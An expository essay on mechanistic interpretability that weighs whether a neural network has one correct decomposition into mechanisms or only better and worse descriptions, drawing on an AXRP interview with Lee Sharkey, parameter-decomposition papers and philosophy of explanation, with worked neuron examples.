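# Does a neural network have one correct explanation, or only better and worse descriptions?

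## The question and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers rather than from instructions that somebody wrote. Training adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the program does its task well, but it does not produce an explanation of how the program works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find one. Researchers divide a network into parts, describe what each part does, and hope to understand the whole from the parts. They have proposed several ways to divide a network, and the results do not agree. This raises the partly technical and partly philosophical question of whether a network has one correct division, which a good method would find, or whether some divisions are just better descriptions than others.

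In a 3 June 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Daniel Filan raised this question with Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher at the company Goodfire. Sharkey and his colleagues had built a method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, that splits a network's parameters into components and tries to use as few of them as possible on any one input. Filan did not see why the count should be per input. The method might explain one input with components 1, 3 and 5 and another with components 2, 4 and 6, even though the network does much the same work on both, and he asked what would push it to use the same three for both. He later suggested that the network really does contain certain mechanisms, and that training pulls both sets of components towards them, so the two sets merge. Sharkey thought that was about right. Filan said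 that in that case the method works because "there is some ground truth decomposition" for it to approach, as opposed to "some constructivist thing" where researchers look for the nicest division they can find. Sharkey replied, "this is a question I haven't quite made up my mind on yet."

His published work leaves the matter equally open. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which introduced the method, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) claim to recover "ground truth mechanisms" in very small networks, but they also write that nobody knows how best to divide networks into mechanisms, "if such mechanisms exist". In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a successor method to a real language model. They concede in a footnote that one must first accept, as a matter of philosophy, that ground-truth mechanisms exist in such networks.

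### Parameters and activations

The smallest working unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a number (a weight), adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative sums into zero. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 2 and −1. If the inputs are 3 and 4, the sum is 2×3 − 1×4 = 2, and the neuron outputs 2. If the inputs are 1 and 4, the sum is −2, and it outputs 0.

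The weights 2 and −1 are *parameters*, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The outputs 2 and 0 are *activations*, the intermediate numbers that a network produces while it processes a particular input. Neurons are arranged in layers, each layer feeds the next, and the weights between two layers form a table of numbers, or matrix. Language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another.

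Anyone who has a network's parameters has, in one sense, a complete account of it, because they can do the multiplications in order and get the exact output. Braun and colleagues grant that such a neuron-by-neuron account is "perfectly accurate", but they object that it is far longer than it needs to be and that its parts have no single meaning. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, yet someone could check every multiplication in it and still not know why it wrote "her" and not "his".

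So an explanation needs bigger parts than single weights. Braun and colleagues reject the obvious candidates, which are the neurons, attention heads and layers that designers built into the network. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things (researchers call such a neuron polysemantic), and one job can be spread across many neurons, several heads or more than one layer. Every layer is also active on every input, so we learn almost nothing from knowing that the third layer was active.

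### Features, mechanisms and components

A *decomposition* is a division of a network's parameters or activations into parts that researchers hope to understand one at a time. Each part in a proposed decomposition is a *component*, whether or not it can be understood on its own. Even the top half of a weight matrix is a component if somebody proposes it as one.

A *mechanism* is a part of the network's computation that does one job, and a component should capture a mechanism. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The mechanism may involve neurons scattered over several layers, but they contend that a single vector implements it. This vector has an entry for every parameter in the network, giving that parameter's contribution to storing the fact. When the network uses the fact, changing the parameters along this vector changes the output.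 When the network doesn't use the fact, removing the vector leaves the output unchanged. The two words need to be kept distinct because the dispute is about whether networks contain mechanisms in this sense, beyond the components that people propose.

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the network's activations. Chris Olah, in a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, traces this intuition to a well-known result about words, "King − Man + Woman = Queen". When programs turn words into lists of numbers, this arithmetic roughly holds for the lists, as though one direction stood for sex and another for royalty.

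In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, giving each feature its own direction. This works when few features are present at once. Two neurons, for example, give a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can fit three features in it by setting their directions 120 degrees apart. A feature of strength 1 then reads as 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others, and a ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero. If two features of strength 1 occur together, each reads as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its actual strength.

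Where superposition occurs, a list of neurons can't serve as a list of features. A popular remedy is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites activations as sums of a few of them. When Anthropic announced its study *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), it reported turning a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The researchers described the number of features as a "knob" they could adjust, with a larger dictionary giving a finer view of the layer. A *transcoder* is similar to an SAE, but it learns to imitate what a layer does, again with only a few units active at a time.

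Neurons may have been dismissed too quickly, however. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that would account for how the model Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects ("The parents … are"). Earlier comparisons had measured the output of a layer, after its last matrix mixes the neurons together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons themselves, one step earlier, and needed about a hundred times fewer units. With a better way of ranking neurons by importance, about 200 of them reproduced nearly the whole effect, which put neurons on par with SAE features. This weakens the assumption that neurons are always the wrong units to study, although the result covers only one grammatical task, and a small set of neurons can matter to a task without each having a single clear meaning.

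### Ablation and description length

*Ablation* means removing or shrinking a part of a network to see whether its output changes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an example from Goodfire in which the model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When researchers remove 18 selected neurons, the model answers "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24. When they remove 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" stays at 0.91, so the selected neurons evidently matter to the answer.

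Ablation also separates two senses in which a decomposition can be faithful. Components are *parameter-faithful* if they add up to the original network's parameters, which can be checked by addition. A description is *mechanistically faithful* if it matches how the network gets its outputs, and not only which outputs it gives. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the components that matter for an input be enough to produce the output, whichever combination of the others is removed. Nobody can run this test in full, since 100 dispensable components allow 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, even without counting those in which a component is only partly shrunk. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for the combinations that do the most damage.

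Many decompositions will survive some testing, so researchers need a way to rank them. One candidate is *description length*, the number of bits needed to state a description in a given language. Under the minimum description length principle, the shortest description is best. Sharkey's example is the days of the week, which a network can represent as points around a circle. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, describing the days as seven separate directions takes 7,000 numbers. Describing them as seven points on a plane takes 2,014 numbers, 2,000 for the two directions that define the plane and 14 for the positions of the points. The second description also shows that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. However, the choice of language affects which description is shortest, because a language that can only list directions one by one has no short way to express "seven points on a plane".

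### Existence, uniqueness and knowability

People who argue over whether a network has a correct explanation are often arguing about three things at once.

One question is whether a correct decomposition exists at all. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as guided by the belief that networks have a mechanistic description that humans can uncover and understand, and adds that the field has no shared formal definition of such a description. The belief could be false for some networks. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, because otherwise it would have no separable parts to find. Sharkey suspects that this assumption fails for some networks. Small networks that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic) may use all their mechanisms on every input, in which case his method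 would return the whole network as a single component, a result he called "a bullet I'm willing to bite".

Another question is whether there is only one correct explanation. The weights (2, −1) of the neuron described earlier are the sum of (2, 0) and (0, −1), but also of (1, 1) and (1, −2), and of infinitely many other pairs. All of these pairs are parameter-faithful, so researchers must add further standards to choose among them. It is an open question whether any reasonable set of standards leaves exactly one pair. In statisticians' terms, a standard of explanation has *identifiability* if only one explanation can meet it.

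The *Lion King* example shows how the problem arises in practice. Yavuz tried similar two-step questions on three smaller models. For each question, he picked 12 neurons and overwrote each of their 4,096 possible subsets with the values those neurons take on a simpler question. Overwriting all 12 made the model prefer the wrong answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to do this. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons. Still, showing that some neurons matter does not settle whether others would have worked as well.

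Even if there is exactly one right decomposition, we may not be able to tell that we have found it, because a wrong explanation can pass many checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, includes a test on a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still had some success in telling favourable sentences from unfavourable ones. Yavuz found a subtler case using questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27 per cent, zeroing random neurons had no such effect, and the result held on new questions. A researcher who stopped at these usual checks could easily have announced a mechanism for capitals. Yavuz then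 replaced the neurons' values with the values they take on *other* capital questions, and almost nothing changed. The neurons had been producing a nearly constant signal that the model needed but that apparently had nothing to do with any particular capital.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes several ways an explanation can go wrong, and three of them correspond loosely to these questions. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit it equally well. Estimation error means that the result shifts with the data or the random starting point. The match between misspecification and the question of existence is the loosest, because a bad fit may only mean that the researcher considered the wrong kinds of explanation.

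### Why researchers turn to toy models

Researchers have no known correct explanation of a large language model to check their own explanations against. A *toy model* is a very small network that researchers train or write by hand for a task chosen so that they can say what the network should be doing. Sharkey told Filan that such a network can have a ground-truth decomposition "because you made it that way", though he then wondered whether even the maker's account is only the best of several descriptions. Braun and colleagues tested their method on three toy models. One passes its features through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than features, another computes more functions than it has neurons, and the third spreads such computations over more than one layer. They report that the method found the known mechanisms in all three, up to a small error.

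This makes toy models the natural place to test the idea of a correct decomposition. It counts against a method if it misses an answer that everyone accepts. But if people cannot agree on the answer even for a network with a handful of neurons, it is hard to see what "ground truth" could mean for a network with billions of parameters. Filan pointed out that the designer of a toy model knows what goes in and what should come out, but that it is much harder to know in advance what computation happens in between, or how to divide it up. In most toy models, the weights were set by training, not by the designer.

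Three views of the matter are on offer.

On the *ground-truth view*, a network has a correct decomposition into parts, and the aim of explanation is to recover it. If a method returns different parts, its result is wrong, even if those parts are convenient.

On the *constructivist view*, decompositions are descriptions that people make, better or worse by criteria that people choose. None of them is simply correct.

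On the *real-patterns view*, a description picks out something real if it compresses what the network does and predicts what it will do. More than one description may pass this test, and each one that does picks out something real.

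## The case that a correct decomposition exists

The ground-truth view starts from the fact that training changes only a network's parameters. Whatever the network can do afterwards, it can do because of something training put into those parameters. Braun and colleagues write that training "etches" mechanisms into the parameters, which is why they look for mechanisms there. On this view, the mechanisms exist whether or not a researcher describes them correctly.

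Another complaint is that a neuron-by-neuron account fails to carve a network "at its joints". The image goes back to Plato, who compared good classification to good butchery. A butcher can cut a carcass anywhere, but the animal's anatomy, which exists before any cutting, makes some cuts better than others.

Braun and colleagues look for a network's mechanisms somewhere between its full list of parameters, which does everything the network does, and a list of zeros, which does nothing. They want the components to add up to the original parameters, as few of them as possible to be needed for each input, and each one to be as simple as possible. They think it is fair to say that a decomposition with all three properties has identified the network's underlying mechanisms.

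Their example of cats and cars shows why this is a claim about the network and not about our tastes. Anyone can define the property "is a cat or a car", and a network that recognises both animals and vehicles has enough information to work out whether a picture fits it. But Braun and colleagues expect their method to return separate cat and car mechanisms, and a cat-or-car mechanism only if the network has machinery dedicated to the combination. The concept doesn't have to seem natural to us, and a network could just as well have a mechanism for something that no human has a word for.

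Braun and colleagues make a similar point about a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix. A transcoder trained on this layer can always use a bigger dictionary to describe it in finer units, a problem known as feature splitting, although the layer still does only one thing. They argue that their own method would return a single component, because adding finer ones would stop the components from summing to the original weights. The sum requirement alone doesn't rule out finer components, since a matrix can be split into pieces that add up to it. But a typical input would then need most of the pieces, which conflicts with the method's demand for few components per input.

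The argument from training shows that the weights contain the causes of the network's behaviour, but it doesn't show that those causes come in parts. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a network's parameters are one long vector with no obvious division, so the claim that the network has natural parts needs a separate argument.

### Networks that contain explanations

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on philosophy of science to defend what they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis, that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They contrast this with treating a network as an oracle that gives predictions without reasons, so that we can trust it only on its track record.

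Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue from generalisation, the ability to handle inputs that were not in the training data. A network that had only memorised its training data would have no basis for handling new inputs, so one that generalises must have learned regularities in the data, which exist because the world has regularities. They equate this kind of structure with compressibility. You can record a pendulum's position at every moment with an endless list of positions, or with an equation and the starting conditions. A network that generalises has learned something like the equation and uses it to compute its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the idealised account of a network's behaviour in terms of this internal structure its *ur-explanation*.

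If a network has an ur-explanation, it makes sense to ask how well a researcher's explanation fits the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. Under their working definition, the intermediate values that the explanation gives at each layer should closely match the network's activations on the data in question. Behavioural faithfulness only requires the final outputs to match.

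They then define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation it seeks. The explanation must be about the network itself, not the wider software around it, and it must be falsifiable. It must also be *ontic* and *causal-mechanistic*, two terms they take from the philosophy of science and illustrate with household examples.

An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. The explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it gives a chain of causes, but it is not ontic because there is no aether. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but skips the steps between the atoms and the cube's weight. The explanation that a metal rod gets longer in a fire because all metals expand when heated cites a law but leaves out the mechanism.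 A causal-mechanistic explanation is that heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them and so lengthens the rod.

An explanation of a network must therefore use features and mechanisms that the network really has, and follow them step by step to the output. The first requirement, the ontic one, expresses the ground-truth view. A constructivist could accept the rest of the definition and still deny that any one set of parts is the real one.

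Features can't be seen directly, so believing that they exist requires an argument. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the "no miracles" argument, which philosophers such as Hilary Putnam used to defend belief in electrons. It holds that the successful predictions of physics would be a miracle if its theories were nowhere near the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply this reasoning to networks, which predict new cases so well that it would be a miracle if their internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations behave like representations when researchers intervene on them, it would be a miracle if the explanation were not roughly the network's own.

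They conclude from this that ur-explanations are well defined and unique. Uniqueness does not follow, because an explanation's success can be good evidence that it is approximately right without being evidence that no other explanation would have succeeded equally well. Their working definition doesn't establish uniqueness either. The complete record of a network's arithmetic on a given input matches the activations perfectly, so nothing could be more faithful by the layer-by-layer standard. They don't regard this record as a good explanation, but only because it is neither concise nor illuminating, which the measure of fit doesn't assess. The Explanatory View explains what it means for an explanation to fit badly, but is much less helpful when two explanations both fit well.

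Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends partly on who wants it. Someone who needs a safety guarantee wants more precision than someone who only wants to steer a model roughly. Methods also have theories built into them. A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder, for example, has already assumed that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. None of this refutes the ground-truth view, because researchers can describe the same facts at many levels of detail. But it does mean that "correct" applies to the ur-explanation, and that researchers publish versions of it for particular readers.

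That reader might still be unable to understand it, a problem Ayonrinde and Jaburi address with their Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form of the principle is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system that contains explanatory knowledge, provided the system belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of it. The threat to the principle is what they call alien concepts, which a network uses but nobody could translate into human terms, however hard they tried. If large networks relied heavily on such concepts, mechanistic interpretability would fail.

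They call the principle a conjecture, offer no argument for it, and leave it to others to define the complexity class. The ground-truth view doesn't depend on the principle. A network might have exactly one correct decomposition into parts that no human will ever understand, which would be a disaster for the research but wouldn't contradict the view.

### Why matching outputs is not enough

Two programs can sort the same list correctly by different methods. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) uses this example to explain a worry that transcoders might reproduce a layer's outputs through a different mechanism from the layer's own. Olah adds that such a transcoder may behave differently from the layer on inputs unlike those it was trained on. People who hold the ground-truth view think a transcoder can plainly be wrong about the layer even when it reproduces the layer's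 outputs, which would make no sense if outputs were all that mattered.

Bushnaq and colleagues give an example that makes this hard to deny. For each of a network's training examples, they invent a simple component whose weights, used alone, happen to give the network's output on that example. They declare each component important only for its own example. They then add a leftover component, equal to the original parameters minus the sum of the invented components, and declare it unimportant everywhere.

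The result is a giant lookup table, though it looks like an excellent decomposition. Its components add up exactly to the network's parameters, so it is parameter-faithful. It needs only one component per example and reproduces every output in the training set. But apart from the subtraction at the end, one can construct it without looking inside the network, and it doesn't help with examples that aren't in the table.

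The neuron from the previous section, with weights (2, −1), illustrates the trick. Suppose the training set has two inputs, (3, 4) and (1, 1), on which the neuron outputs 2 and 1. Someone who knew only these outputs could invent a first component, (0, 0.5), which gives 2 on the first input, and a second component, (1, 0), which gives 1 on the second. The leftover is (1, −1.5), and the three sum to (2, −1). On a new input, (4, 1), the neuron outputs 7, but the first component gives 0.5 and the second gives 4.

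Ablation shows that the lookup table is not a correct decomposition. According to the table, only the first component matters on the input (3, 4), so removing either or both of the others should not change the output.

| Components kept | Combined weights | Output on (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (0, 0.5) | 2 |
| First and second | (1, 0.5) | 5 |
| First and leftover | (1, −1) | 0 |
| All three | (2, −1) | 2 |

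Removing both "unimportant" components together gives the right answer, 2, but removing either one alone gives the wrong answer. The second component and the leftover both affect this input, and they seem irrelevant only because their effects cancel. A researcher who tested only the joint removal might therefore wrongly conclude that the decomposition works. This is why Bushnaq and colleagues want every combination of removals to be harmless, not just the removal of all the unimportant components at once. By that standard, two components that cancel in this way both count as important, so the lookup table loses its one advantage of needing so few components.

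The stricter test also matters because researchers usually begin by explaining single inputs and want to build up to an account of the whole network. If one set of components explains one input and another set explains a second, Bushnaq and colleagues want the two sets together to give approximately the right output on both inputs. Otherwise, the explanations of single inputs do not combine into a larger one. The lookup table fails this requirement because its first and second components together give 5 and 1.5, where the neuron gives 2 and 1.

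However, the test's reliability depends on the data. With only these two inputs, a subtler false decomposition still passes. The components (−2, 2) and (4, −3) add up to (2, −1). The first gives 2 on (3, 4) and 0 on (1, 1), and the second gives 0 on (3, 4) and 1 on (1, 1). Each can be removed or shrunk on the other's input without changing the output, yet each only memorises one example. The decomposition fails on a third input, (4, 1), where the components contribute −6 and 13 and both are needed to produce 7. A neuron with two weights can have at most two such components that don't affect each other's examples. Real training sets have far more examples than a layer has dimensions, so memorised components soon interfere with each other, and this is the main reason the test can rule them out.

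The lookup table shows that a decomposition can be parameter-faithful without being mechanistically faithful. The reverse is also possible, at least under a looser definition of mechanistic faithfulness, which requires only that every ablation in the description correspond to some change in the original network's weights. Suppose a network has three mechanisms, A, B and C. There must be a set of weights for every combination of ablations, such as one for the network without A and another for the network without A and B. But the weights for A alone, B alone and C alone don't have to add up to the original weights. If A and B both rely on the same weight, which has the value 1, then that weight must be 1 in the network with only A and in the network with only B, so adding the two gives 2 instead of the original 1.

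Parameter-faithfulness is therefore an additional requirement. A researcher who insists on it would have to treat the shared weight as a separate component, which may be a less natural way to describe the network. But even the looser standard probably excludes many transcoders, because switching off one of a transcoder's units may not correspond to any possible change to the layer's weights.

All this strongly supports one part of the ground-truth view. Some decompositions are wrong about a network even though they get every output right, and experiments on the network can show that they are wrong. Constructivists have to account for this.

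The ablation test gives weaker support to the idea that there is a single right answer, because it only rules out candidates. A decomposition that treats the whole network as one component passes trivially, since there is nothing to ablate. Bushnaq and colleagues need a separate requirement, that components be simple, to exclude it, and they admit they have no principled general measure of how simple a component is.

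They are also unsure how strict the test should be. Unused circuitry always interferes a little with the rest of the network, and a determined search for harmful ablations can sometimes find ones whose small effects add up enough to change the output. A completely strict test would then reject decompositions that seem perfectly good. Their own decomposition of a language model is far from completely robust. They suggest considering which ablations researchers would realistically want to perform, and on which inputs. They argue that the supposedly unused circuits really are somewhat involved in the computation, so leaving them out gives a much shorter description that is "*mostly* mechanistically faithful", and that this tradeoff is usually worthwhile.

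The ground-truth view can accommodate this if it treats the short description as an approximation to a longer true one. But then the correct decomposition is longer and messier than the list of components anyone would want to read, and we choose how far to depart from it.

### What the view has to assume

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not to the same degree. This amounts to assuming that the network is modular, with distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. They have some grounds for this, because on any given input, some of a network's parameters have no effect. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero, the weights leading out of it contribute nothing for that input. Other weights respond only to directions that are absent from the activations on that input.

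Having idle parameters on each input is not enough to show that a correct decomposition exists. The idle parameters could form a different, overlapping set on every input and never group into units that recur. The fact that a decomposition of a language model uses few components at a time is also weak evidence, because researchers trained the decomposition to use few.

Sharkey suspects that the small networks that do clock arithmetic have no separable parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an existing account of how such a network works as an example of an explanatorily faithful explanation. If both are right, a network can have a faithful step-by-step explanation without having parts that work separately. The claim that a correct explanation exists would then be different from the claim that a correct decomposition exists, and the arguments from philosophy of science would mostly support the first.

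A deeper assumption is that a network has elementary parts at all. Suppose a language model represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions, which stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants and respond to the elephant direction. Others respond to size, whether the large thing is an elephant, a house or an economy. If we describe the activations as a list of animals, the size circuit has a thousand small connections and seems too complicated to understand, but if we describe them as a list of attributes, the elephant circuit is spread across fifty of them. We can't just add the two lists together, because each already accounts for all of the activations and we would count everything twice.

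Someone who holds the ground-truth view can reply that both kinds of feature can be real, because different circuits use them, and that the mistake was to demand one dictionary for all the activations. We should instead find the circuits first and then see what each one responds to. This is a good reply, and it is a large part of the case for decomposing parameters instead of activations. But it still depends on an assumption, now that the circuits themselves come in definite units. They may not, and every proposed unit may have no clear boundary with its neighbours or may divide again on closer inspection.

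Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim to have settled this. They describe components that meet all their criteria as "strong candidates" for a network's ground-truth mechanisms, and they attach their footnote about what one must first accept "philosophically" to this sentence. With a language model, researchers have only the criteria to go on. Someone who believes in ground truth will take success on the criteria as evidence that the components are mechanisms that were there all along, while a constructivist can accept the same test results as showing that the components are a good description and hold that there is nothing further to discover.

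## The case that explanations are descriptions we choose

Sharkey told Filan that he hadn't made up his mind about ground truth, but he gave an argument against it. His example was a toy network that somebody designed, which should be the best case for the ground-truth view.

Suppose you designed a network, and someone offers you a description of it that is equivalent to yours but has more components than it needs, or more complicated ones. Sharkey thinks you wouldn't call it false, but would say "sure, kind of" and add that the explanation you had in your head while designing the network is better. But then your explanation is better because it is simpler, and being the designer's gives it no special standing. Sharkey suggested that there may be no ground-truth explanation even of a network you designed yourself. People can debate whether one exists for networks that nobody designed, but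 we most prefer the shortest, simplest explanation.

The neuron with weights (2, −1) has a rival description of this kind. Suppose its designer describes it as two components, (2, 0) and (0, −1), one for each input. Someone else could describe it as three components that add up to the same weights: (1, 0), another (1, 0), and (0, −1). Ablation can't rule out the rival description, because removing one copy of (1, 0) has the same effect as halving (2, 0). If both copies are counted as important whenever (2, 0) is, the two descriptions pass and fail the same tests. The only objection to the rival is that it uses three components when two are enough.

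Someone who believes in ground truth can reply that the two descriptions are compatible. A two-metre plank has two one-metre halves whether or not anyone saws it, so describing the halves doesn't contradict calling it one plank. Sharkey's argument therefore depends on what he means by "equivalent". If he means only that the descriptions give the same outputs, the argument fails, because the lookup table in the previous section gave the right outputs and was still wrong about the network. If he means that they give the same result for every ablation, the rival may be the same account with redundant detail. He would have a much stronger case if two descriptions passed every reasonable test and still divided the network along different lines.

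Filan later pointed out that it is hard to know in advance how a toy network's computation divides into parts. Sharkey replied that, since there may be several equivalent descriptions, "we really just have to be opinionated about what constitutes a good explanation". In his own method, a good explanation must be faithful to the network, use few active components and be simple.

Sharkey is less attached to the details of his method. It measures a component's complexity by adding up the ranks of its matrices across layers, where rank is roughly the number of independent directions a matrix acts on. This treats layers as special, and Sharkey said he was open to a measure that didn't. A different measure could change which division of the same network into components is simplest.

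### How many parts a car has

Filan tested the method on an imaginary car. Whenever the car is on, the steering wheel affects its direction and the speedometer shows its speed. Describing the two together takes as much detail as describing them separately, but they count as one active component instead of two. A method that favors fewer active components should therefore treat them as a single part, which seems wrong.

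Sharkey replied that he was taking a "functionalist stance", which requires us to first say what function of the car we want to explain. Suppose the function is to get a person from A to B, in a country that doesn't require speedometers, and the driver doesn't care about speed. We can remove the speedometer and the journey goes much as before, so the speedometer is separate from whatever does the driving. If the driver does look at it, the best way to divide the car into parts may be different. If we leave the driver out, Sharkey said, the speedometer is attached to the engine as part of one causal process, and we can't split them. The brakes are easier to separate from the engine, because we can remove them without changing anything when nobody is braking.

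Filan drew a different lesson. A mechanic can put the car on a treadmill and check the speedometer while the steering wheel does nothing. Looking at enough situations lets us tell the parts apart; otherwise, we might "inappropriately merge" them. Sharkey thought this was a reasonable takeaway too.

But the two lessons are in tension. If the purpose of the explanation determines the parts, someone with a narrow purpose can merge the steering wheel and the speedometer without making a mistake. If the merger is inappropriate, the car had two parts all along and the person didn't look hard enough. Which is right depends on whether the explanation has to cover the treadmill case.

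The same problem arises for the neuron. The table compares the designer's pair of components with another pair that also adds up to (2, −1).

| Input | Contributions of (2, 0) and (0, −1) | Contributions of (1, 1) and (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| (0, −1) | 0 and 1 | −1 and 2 |
| (1, −1) | 2 and 1 | 0 and 3 |
| (2, 1) | 4 and −1 | 3 and 0 |

The designer's pair is better if the neuron only ever receives inputs like those in the top two rows, because each input then needs only one component. The other pair is better, for the same reason, if the neuron only receives inputs like those in the bottom two rows. The previous section rejected a division much like the second pair because it failed on a new input. That objection was fair only if the explanation was supposed to cover that input.

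Sharkey accepts that what a network does depends on its inputs. He said that, ideally, decomposing a language model on its training text and on altered versions of that text would give the same components. He expects this to fail if the alterations are adversarial enough. Someone who believes in ground truth can say that the choice of inputs is part of the question, and that once the inputs are chosen, the network determines the answer. This is reasonable, but a decomposition is then correct only relative to a set of inputs that somebody picked.

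### Many levels, none of them privileged

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object more generally to the metaphor of carving a network at its joints, because it assumes that a complex system has one natural decomposition regardless of what we are trying to explain.

Their counterexamples come from the life sciences. Some biologists study ecosystems, and others study organisms, organs, cells or molecules. Someone studying a brain circuit may treat the firing of a neuron as a simple step. Someone else may explain that step by another mechanism, the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Both accounts are mechanistic, and the lower-level one is no more real than the other. Which one matters more depends on what the researcher wants to do.

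Philosophers call this position *explanatory pluralism*. It holds that understanding something often takes several models that don't reduce to one another, each suited to a different aim. Williams and colleagues conclude that we should judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention across different research contexts, rather than by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure.

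Another argument for pluralism starts from what an explanation is. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), which reviews philosophers' accounts of explanation, describes explanations as answers to why-questions. Context affects what counts as an answer. Suppose a language model writes "her". If we ask why it didn't write "his", the answer will involve whatever tracks the sex of the person in the text, but if we ask why it didn't write "the", it will involve grammar. These explanations pick out different parts of the network, and neither is wrong.

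All this makes it hard to believe that only one level of description is correct. But the biologists' accounts in the example are compatible, because the membrane channels are inside the neuron and the neuron is inside the circuit. Someone could accept every level and still think that each has one correct decomposition. To rule this out, a pluralist needs rival decompositions at the same level, and the examples from biology don't provide them.

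Both sides appeal to causal abstraction, a mathematical framework that is compatible with either view. It defines when a high-level description of a network, such as an algorithm, matches the causes at work in its low-level details. Williams and colleagues see it as part of a pluralist turn, because it lets descriptions at different levels serve different goals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions it in connection with "mechanistic realism", the view that a network implements a particular algorithm, because the framework defines what it takes to implement one.

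### What it takes to have one meaning

Many researchers hope to replace polysemantic neurons with *monosemantic* units, which each have a single meaning. This looks like a property that a unit either has or lacks, but *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, finds five tests for it in current research:

- The unit fires on a coherent set of inputs.
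- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in ordinary language covers its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the network's computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

A unit can pass a test of meaning and fail a test of causal role. For example, a unit might fire on all Arabic text and nothing else, but no later part of the network might use its output. Researchers who ask only about meaning would probably be satisfied with this unit. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, describes a monosemantic unit as one whose activation reliably corresponds to a specific semantic pattern.

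*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of the disagreement disappears once we recognize that the tests serve different purposes. Some give inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, and others identify properties that make a unit easy for people to understand. Only two conditions define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the network's computation, and dividing it further must not improve the explanation "at the chosen level of grain".

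The causal condition is about the network, but the condition about further division depends on what we choose to explain. Splitting a unit that fires for dogs into breeds probably adds nothing if we want to know how the network tells animals from vehicles, but we may need the breeds to explain how it tells greyhounds from poodles. So the same unit could be monosemantic in one study and not in another, and both studies could be right.

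### What a list of features might leave out

Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that the world comes with a natural set of simple concepts for networks to represent. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (lsgos, 2024), an essay giving his own views, he asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is more or less simple than "dog".

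We can't determine which description of a model is correct just by learning a larger dictionary. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. Six directions are enough to describe this, one for each colour and each shape, but a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary might learn nine, one for each combination. The larger dictionary looks more detailed, but it doesn't show that the model combines colours with shapes.

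Smith accepts that networks represent many features as directions, and that there is good evidence for this. He doubts the stronger claim that everything a network computes consists of such features, each with a meaning we can grasp in isolation. For example, many computer programs repeat a step and keep count of the repetitions. The count has a definite function, but it doesn't represent anything in the program's input or output, and nobody could understand it without understanding the program. A network might contain something similar. It would easily pass the causal test for monosemanticity, but a researcher who labels features by looking at the inputs that activate them most would struggle to say what it was.

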